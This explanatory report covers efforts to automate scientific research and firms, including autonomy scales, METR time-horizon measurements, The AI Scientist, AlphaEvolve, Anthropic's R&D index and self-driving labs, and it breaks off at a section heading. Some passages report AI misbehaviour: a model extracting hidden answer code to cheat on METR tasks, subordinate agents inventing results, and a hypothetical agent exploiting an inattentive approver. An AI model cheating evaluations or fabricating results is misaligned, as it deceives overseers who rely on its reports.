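# Fully automated science and fully automated firms: how they would work, what they would change and what could go wrong

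## What full automation of research and of firms means

Full automation of research means that AI systems do every task in an investigation, including choosing what to investigate next, so the work continues without any human decision. Full automation of a firm means that software decides what to sell, whom to pay and where to invest, and the firm can keep trading without any person having to act. Neither exists yet, but there are a growing number of partial cases in laboratories, in shops and inside the companies that build AI. People use words such as "autonomous" and "AI-run" for quite different arrangements among these cases.

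Most of these cases rely on AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal, email or a bank account. On its own, a model only turns an input into an output, usually text. Software called a scaffold connects the model to its tools, stores notes from earlier steps, holds its standing instructions and, where several agents work together, divides the work among them. A poor scaffold can make a good model perform badly, so METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, picks and adjusts a scaffold for each new model before the main test, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

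### The steps of research and the functions of a firm

A research project usually has seven steps: choosing a question, proposing a hypothesis, designing a test, running the experiment, analysing the data, writing up the result and submitting it for peer review. Researchers often return to earlier steps. They may have to redesign the test after an experiment fails, and a reviewer's objection may lead them to drop the hypothesis.

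The steps of research differ in how quickly their success can be judged. A computer can check in seconds whether an analysis script runs, but it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking. This affects what AI systems learn to do, because reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

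A firm's functions all run at once, with no such natural sequence. Strategy sets what business the firm is in. Finance raises money and tracks where it goes. Buying finds suppliers, production makes the goods or provides the service, and selling covers pricing, advertising and dealing with customers. Hiring recruits and manages staff. Compliance keeps the firm within the law and maintains the records that prove it. Several of these functions involve outsiders who may be late, dishonest or hard to reach, which is less of a problem when analysing a dataset.

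### Tasks, processes and organisations

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable end, such as writing an analysis script or reordering candles. A process is a chain of tasks and the decisions that link them, such as running an experiment, reading the result and choosing the next experiment. An organisation runs many processes, decides which to start or abandon, holds the money and is accountable for the outcome.

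Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. If an agent gets each of the seven steps of research right 90% of the time, its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will complete all seven without an error only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Human teams also make mistakes at every step, but they catch many of them before the next step begins, and an automated process needs some other way to do this.

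Automating a whole firm is an even larger ambition. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh imagines a company in which all the workers and managers are AIs. At least one startup, Andon Labs, is pursuing a version of this. According to its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, it wants to build "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

### Levels of autonomy

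Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. The car industry has its own levels for driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user.

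| Level | The user's role | Who plans and acts | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user, with help from the agent on request | Controls the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both, often in parallel | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent, which turns to the user only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential | Approves, rejects or supplies a password |
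| 5 | Observer | The agent alone | Reads the activity log or uses an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues distinguish them with the example of an agent writing a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3 the agent asks what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it has already chosen a format and asks only for a yes or no.

Autonomy on this scale is the developer's choice and is separate from capability. A very capable agent operates at a low level if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while a simple program that does sums in the background all day operates at a high one. A system's level therefore does not measure the quality of its work, even at level 5. Feng and colleagues place The AI Scientist, a program that produces machine-learning papers, at that level, whereas *Defining AI Agents* (2026),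 a compendium of definitions, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. These claims are compatible because the top level of one scale in the compendium requires a system to be able to perform all tasks without oversight or control, which is much more demanding than a design that leaves the user out.

The scale does not measure whether people still decide anything, so one has to ask separately what the people do. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, and that can be another AI. A firm in which every agent waits for a second agent's approval would therefore score level 4 throughout, even if no people worked there.

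### The roles that people may keep

People can keep five roles. An owner is entitled to the profits and can sell or close the enterprise. A goal-setter states what the system should achieve. An approver accepts or rejects decisions before they take effect, and a checker examines the work during or after it and reports any problems. A physical worker does the tasks that robots cannot yet do, or cannot do cheaply.

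Automating a single task leaves people in all five roles and changes little except how someone spends part of their time. Automating a process removes the people who linked its tasks together, though someone still sets the goal and may approve or check work at chosen points. Once AI runs the whole organisation, people may still do physical work, but the owner may be the only person with any say in how it is run, and even the goal may have been written years earlier.

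A laboratory might have software that chooses each experiment, robots that perform it, and staff who only load samples. The software makes every decision from design through analysis, and it works at level 5 if nobody has to approve the next run. But the process is still not fully automated, because it stops when the staff go home. The laboratory as an organisation is hardly automated at all, since people chose the research question, bought the robots and will decide whether to believe and publish the results.

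Andon Market, a shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in spring 2026, is close to the reverse. Its owners gave an AI agent $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports. The agent handles hiring, inventory, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). This is an AI-run firm, meaning a business whose operating decisions AI makes even if people own it or do its physical work, but it is not fully automated. Andon Labs owns the shop, sets its goal and formally employs the staff, as Fortune (2026) notes. The agent's day-to-day autonomy looks like level 4. *On Running a Real Business*, a text the agent generated, describes it making most decisions alone and turning to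 a human "Board" when something blocks it. The level is tentative because that account is the AI's own.

Both the laboratory and the shop have staff who do physical work, but people still make the most important decisions in the laboratory, while in the shop they have handed many of those decisions over. Counting the humans on site is therefore a poor way to compare how automated the two are.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

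When you delegate decisions to someone who knows more than you do, it is hard to get them to act in your interest. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. (They used "agent" for the person who acts on your behalf long before there were AI agents.) Shareholders have this problem with chief executives, and they use audits, bonuses and the threat of dismissal to limit it.

With AI systems, the same difficulty has two parts, alignment and oversight. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. An agent told to raise a shop's profit could find better stock or ignore requests for refunds. The instruction permits both, but the owner meant only the first. Oversight is the means by which people see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. Oversight matters more when alignment is less certain, but it can weaken over time. Feng and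 colleagues warn that a bored approver starts to approve without reading, and that a misaligned agent could use this to gain more and more freedom.

Dwarkesh argues that full automation would eliminate the principal-agent problem inside the firm, because copies of one AI have no private careers to put ahead of the company's interests. He makes a large exception in a footnote, where he says the problem would get worse between the AI management and the shareholders, because the management would know everything that happens in the firm while the shareholders would know about as little as they do now. He gives his overall picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. His claim about the inside of the firm also assumes that the AI is aligned, since copies that shared a wrong aim would cooperate in pursuing it.

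### Why research and firms belong together

Research produces new technology, and firms deploy it, earn money and pay for more research. This loop is already short in AI companies because the product helps build its successor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a November 2026 METR investigation found that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, measured by the historical pace. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants.

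So far, laboratories and firms have also depended on people who can refuse, report or correct. A technician notices that the freezer failed overnight and throws the samples away. An accountant refuses to sign the accounts, or a warehouse clerk calls the regulator. Descriptions of how an organisation works rarely mention these checks, because they are nobody's main job. If AI agents replace the people who make them, the checks disappear too unless someone builds them in.

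### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t is the time that a person needs, the curve has the form

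p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours. It does not measure how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon: with b equal to 1, the task length for 80% success is a quarter of h.

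By this measure, the best models of early 2026 could succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person one or two working days, though the uncertainty is very large. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust,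 but it did conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

Outside analysts have found the trend in METR's time horizons more robust than the individual estimates. METR first put the doubling time at about seven months, and later readings put it nearer four. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings contain a systematic error. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a horizon based on 50% success gives no information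 about reliability. A 50% success rate would be too low for a job such as bookkeeping, but the objection is slightly overstated because METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

The larger doubt is whether tidy test tasks resemble real work. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that its human timings come from people with little prior context, who are more like new hires than established employees. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next round of measurements, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

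OpenAI's internal figures point the same way. *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents, working alone, succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data prove the test-based charts badly overstate what agents can do. Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured, because a task that takes four hours for a researcher who knows the project could take METR's newcomers far longer. The success rate also varied widely with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

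## How AI systems carry out research on a computer

Machine learning is one of the easiest sciences to automate from end to end, because most of its experiments are computer programs. An agent can write an experiment, run it and read the result without ordering materials or booking an instrument. The best-documented system that covers the whole process is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built with academic researchers in Britain and Canada. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented a first version, which could generate hundreds of "medium-quality" papers in a week. The developers then gave the system more freedom, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes the full design.

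### From an idea to a finished paper

A person starts The AI Scientist by naming a subfield of machine learning. A language model then builds an archive of research ideas, using earlier ideas as starting points for new ones. For each idea, it writes a title, a reason the question is interesting and a plan for the experiments. Next, the system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. This check could miss a paper that describes the same idea in different terms.

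The experiments can run in two ways. In the simpler mode, people supply a working program for a standard experiment, and the system modifies it in up to five experiments, one after another. In the more open-ended mode, it writes its own code from scratch and uses a tree search, which means that it tries many versions of an experiment and builds on the ones that work. Each version is a node in the tree, and the search goes like this:

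1. A model writes a plan and the code, and the system runs the code for up to an hour.
2. If the code crashes, the system saves the error message and labels the node "buggy".
3. If the code runs, the system draws graphs of the results. A second model, which can interpret images, looks for faults such as missing legends or misleading graphs. Any fault also earns the node a "buggy" label.
4. The system picks several nodes to build on at once. Some of the time it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise a model picks the most promising working node, going by its results and the quality of its graphs, and the system tries to improve on it.

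The search has four stages. The system first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings until training is stable on at least two datasets. It then runs the main experiments, and finally runs ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to measure how much each contributes. At the end of each stage, a model chooses the best node as the starting point for the next.

In one run, the system studied image classifiers that take shortcuts, such as recognising a digit by its colour instead of its shape. It built a set of coloured digits and tested whether slowing learning in certain parts of the network would make the classifier rely less on the shortcut. It fixed a crash in training, added photographs of faces and birds to see whether the result held for other images, and then varied the parts of its method one by one.

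Picking the best-looking result at every stage is statistically risky because some results look good by luck. The system partly guards against this by repeating experiments with different random seeds and calculating the mean and the spread.

A model writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template from the system's notes and graphs. The system searches the literature again for work to cite and writes a justification for each citation. The image model also checks that every caption matches its figure. The whole process takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours, depending on the problem.

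### The automated reviewer

Human experts could not grade hundreds of these papers, so Lu and colleagues built a separate program, the Automated Reviewer. It writes five independent reviews of each paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

The team tested the program on papers that people had submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes all its decisions. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the program also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Flipping a coin would score 50%. For comparison, Lu and colleagues used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees.

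| Reviewer | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The 2025 papers are the better test, because the model could not have been trained on those decisions. On these papers the program matches the human committee's balanced accuracy, but it tends to make the opposite mistake. It accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected, while the human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted. This comparison is rough, since the two conferences received different papers. A journal that relied only on such a program to select papers would publish a lot of weak work.

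Lu and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers that The AI Scientist wrote with models released between 2023 and 2025. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments per paper. The average paper written with the newest models was close to the borderline for acceptance at a conference workshop. The upward trend is plausible, but the Automated Reviewer is a lenient grader, and some of the gain could come from polish rather than substance.

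### The peer-review test

Lu and colleagues also sought blind reviews of three AI-generated manuscripts. With the organisers' consent, they submitted them to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop on interesting negative results in deep learning. The reviewers knew that AI had generated some of the workshop's 43 papers, but not which ones.

One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell short. As planned, the team withdrew the successful paper after the review because it did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for disclosing such work.

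People had chosen which papers to send. They gave the system the theme of the workshop and picked the most promising output at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right. Nobody edited the ideas, the code or the text. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a greater total cost. But the success rate of one in three applies to papers that experts had already screened, and the rate for unscreened papers would presumably be lower.

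The workshop was also fairly easy to get into. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, so it would have accepted about two of three typical submissions. When the team reviewed the three papers itself, it judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

A single acceptance is weak evidence because peer review is inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, the two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. It also points out that a developer can submit many machine-written papers and report only the successes. Lu and colleagues avoided that problem by submitting to one venue and reporting all three results.

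The AI Scientist's common failures include minor errors, such as duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. More seriously, it also produces naive ideas, tests them without enough rigour, and writes code that does not implement the idea the paper describes. The faulty code is the most worrying failure for readers because they would have to inspect it to find the mismatch.

### Searching for answers that a program can score

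AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms and does not write papers, so it avoids the problem of judging them. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs any candidate and returns a score. A language model proposes changes to the code, the evaluator scores each new version, and the system keeps good versions to build on in later proposals. It can repeat this cycle thousands of times.

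Nearly all of the language model's proposals in this design can be wrong, because a bad one wastes only the computing power needed to test it. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues reported that the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method they knew of. They also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

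Agents now use similar loops to work on machine learning itself. Kirgis and colleagues list a project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. The score combined training speed with the quality of the finished model.

This kind of search depends on its evaluator, so somebody has to know in advance what a good answer looks like and express it as a number that a computer can calculate quickly. That is possible for the speed of an algorithm, but nobody has a formula for whether a theory explains anything or whether a question deserves a year of work. The search will also exploit any mistake in the evaluator, because a program that scores well through such a mistake can get the same score as one that solves the problem.

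### Reading the literature and analysing data

Other systems work on questions from the natural sciences, where no program can score the answer. Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), produces hypotheses for people to test in a laboratory. Several agents search the literature, propose explanations and criticise one another's proposals. The system then ranks the hypotheses in a tournament. A model compares two at a time, and the winner gains rating points, as in chess.

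A tournament like this measures which hypotheses a model rates highly, so the developers looked for outside checks. On a set of difficult science questions with known answers, responses with higher ratings were more often correct. The developers also asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question that a team at Imperial College London had answered but not yet published in full. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's finding. This was impressive but not quite a clean test, because the team had published part of the answer in 2023.

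Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad research goal and works for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents write code to analyse the data while others read papers, and all use a shared record of what the system has found so far. Its final report links each statement to the code or paper that supports it, so people can check it.

Mitchener and colleagues, in *Kosmos* (2025), asked independent scientists to do that checking on a sample of statements, and the scientists judged about 79% of the statements accurate. Accuracy was roughly 86% for statements about data analysis and 82% for statements about the literature, but only 58% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. Scientists usually want the interpretations most, so a report can be mostly accurate and still mislead them on its main point.

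### Agents on unpublished research questions

The AI Scientist's workshop papers came from models that are now more than a year old. Kirgis and colleagues tested much stronger models in what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

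Two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 provided the research questions. The first was whether people can measure and control a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, by changing the model's numerical weights. The second was how to raise an alarm when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for graphics processors and full access to the web.

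The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold and, after the agents had submitted drafts, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer prose. The agents did better than experts had predicted. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed before the experiment expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

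Even so, the original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The reviewers found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow.

The problems began early in both projects. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small tests on data it had artificially altered. It then wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

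They also made poor use of criticism. A reviewing agent read the drafts in about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts who came later, but it mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both about the same weight. They usually added caveats or narrowed their claims, even though the objections called for a different experiment. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

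Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more attractive. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to test whether the earlier scaffold had caused the problems. This agent did better at finding a realistic dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. It also spent money too fast rather than too little, using the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

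Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, a bias they disclose. These limits don't make the rejections look doubtful, because the reviewers' objections were so basic, but they are a reason not to generalise from two questions to all of AI research.

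### Judgement and execution

The results so far suggest that AI systems are much better at execution than at judgement. Execution means carrying out a step that someone has already chosen, while judgement means choosing which steps are worth taking and noticing when to give up on them. AlphaEvolve does well because people supply the judgement in advance by writing the evaluator. Kosmos is more reliable when it runs an analysis than when it interprets one.

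In the shadow evaluations, both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early attempts. The agents failed when those hypotheses did not work out and they needed a better test or a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into a belief.

Anthropic sees a similar gap in its own models. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the company calls the missing ability "research taste", the judgement to decide which problems are worth solving. Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment extremely fast, but it still falls well short at choosing the goal. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes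 80% of its own code*.

Training could narrow the gap if there were a reliable way to score judgement. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide one, because their agents' reviewers correctly rejected bad drafts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The Automated Reviewer has the opposite weakness of accepting some papers that a conference ought to reject, so a model trained on its scores could learn to write bad papers that look convincing.

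### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure their own progress

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set this target in October 2025, along with the more ambitious goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports.

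The definition includes no success rate, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has met it. Much of the supporting evidence is about how heavily the company uses agents. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices. eWeek points out that the workday figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

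OpenAI's success rates are more informative, but they also have gaps. An AI classifier decides whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Open-ended research probably makes up a large part of the excluded tasks, because its outcome is often unclear. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

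Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to capture in a single number how automated its research is as a whole. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposes tracking the automation of AI research directly instead of extrapolating from what is easy to measure. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as the level where Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

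Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI shared each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement.

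Anthropic's models therefore rated their own work. If Claude tends to overstate its contribution, the index will be too high, and using a second copy of Claude as the judge would not correct an error that both copies share. Written records may also miss decisions that people make in conversation, which could be the most important ones.

Even if every rating is right, a modest improvement in the models could have caused much of the jump from under 1% to 26%. The index counts tasks that cross a line between two levels, so this could have happened if a lot of work was just below AL4 in February. That would be a real change in how people at Anthropic work, but it would not mean that Claude had become 26 times more capable.

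A high index is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, because an agent that does all the engineering could count as leading many tasks even if a person chooses the question and judges the result. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the development of leading AI models depends on open-ended research, as opposed to steady improvement on targets that a computer can score. If it depends mostly on steady improvement, AI companies could automate a great deal of their work before their agents acquire good judgement. Neither company's figures establish whether automation has made research as a whole faster.

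Outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies for evidence on automated AI research, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that do not rely on capability tests, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations within the company, with access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could rate a sample of the 15,000 tasks themselves.

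## Automated laboratories and the hazards of running them

An experiment on software needs only a computer, but in most sciences researchers have to mix, heat, grow or measure something physical. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots perform it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. People still set the goal. A chemist might ask for the recipe that makes a material glow most brightly, and the laboratory would run experiments overnight to search for it.

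### How the laboratory chooses an experiment

The search relies on a statistical model of the results so far. The model predicts the result of every recipe the laboratory could try and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is usually small for recipes close to ones already tested, and large for the rest. A selection rule uses these predictions to pick an experiment. Robots carry it out, instruments measure the product, and the software updates the model with the measurement before the cycle starts again. This combination of model and rule is called Bayesian optimisation. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) describes it as the most widely used way to find the most informative next experiment.

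One common rule is to pick the experiment with the highest expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)]

Here x is a candidate experiment, such as a certain mixture at a certain temperature, f(x) is its still unknown result, and f* is the best result so far. The "max" replaces a negative difference with zero, because a worse result doesn't change the best one so far. E is the average over all possible results, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

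Suppose the best yield so far is 60%. If the model predicts with certainty that recipe A would yield 62%, A's expected improvement is 2 percentage points. Recipe B has an equal chance of yielding 40% or 70%. Its average of 55% is below the record, but it has a 50% chance of a 10-point gain, so its expected improvement is 5 points and the rule picks B. The laboratory therefore tries risky recipes early on, then spends more time refining the best ones as results reduce the uncertainty.

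The PoLARIS platform used a loop of this kind to search for brighter lead-free nanomaterials and ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, an Arabic news report. Each reaction took place in a tiny flowing droplet. The algorithm adjusted the ingredients, temperature and reaction time within a range the scientists had set.

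Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much these choices help. Their main measure is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a goal divided by the number the self-driving laboratory needs. The median was 6, with a wide range, and the factor tended to be higher when there were more variables to adjust. It depends heavily on the reference strategy, since a skilled chemist is harder to beat than random sampling.

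### Adam, the robot scientist

Laboratories that choose their own experiments are older than today's language models. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland et al., 2009) describes Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied baker's yeast. Biologists thought certain chemical reactions took place in yeast but didn't know which genes encoded the enzymes responsible. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to propose candidate genes. It then grew strains that each lacked one of these genes, added selected nutrients, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast.

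Adam tested 20 hypotheses, and the results supported 12 for which there was no earlier evidence. Six of the others already had strong support in the literature, but Adam tested them because its database was incomplete. King and colleagues tested three of the proposed genes by hand, using purified proteins, and confirmed all three.

The researchers called the new knowledge "modest", which seems right. People had supplied the model of yeast, chosen the problem and built equipment for one kind of experiment. The machine could run unattended for a few days, though the researchers advised keeping a technician nearby.

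A more recent yeast laboratory, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, uses a language model to design experiments and turn them into instructions for robots. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the system generated 1,933 hypotheses. The researchers selected some involving five amino acids to test, and they still did part of the physical work. A large number of hypotheses is not much of an achievement in itself, because generating one takes far less work than testing it.

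### A-Lab and the dispute over its new materials

A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders. People give it a list of compounds that should be stable according to calculations, and it tries to make them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how models trained on published recipes propose the ingredients and the temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them and measure the product by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern that depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, another algorithm uses what it has learned about the intermediate reactions to propose a new recipe.

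The paper first appeared with "novel materials" in its title and reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues checked each claimed product and concluded that none was a new material. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was not yet reliable. They also objected that the predictions gave each element its own set of positions in the crystal, when different elements in real materials often share positions at random, which chemists call disorder. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known disordered materials.

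Szymanski and colleagues published an author correction in 2026 after reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. These changes lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. The correction also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

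The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target material as a success. Its account of what A-Lab made can therefore be correct even if, as Leeman and colleagues argue, chemists had made much of it before. The paper is decent evidence that robots can carry out this kind of synthesis, but it no longer supports the claim that A-Lab discovered dozens of materials.

The feedback loop also accounted for only a few of the 36 successes. Thirty came from recipes that the models had based on the literature. The adaptive algorithm improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced none of the target. A-Lab tried 353 recipes in all, and about 30% of them produced their target.

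Confusion between ordered and disordered materials has continued since then. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) gives the example of MatterGen, Microsoft's tool for predicting materials, which proposed an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but the synthesis produced a disordered form.

### A language model in charge of a cloud laboratory

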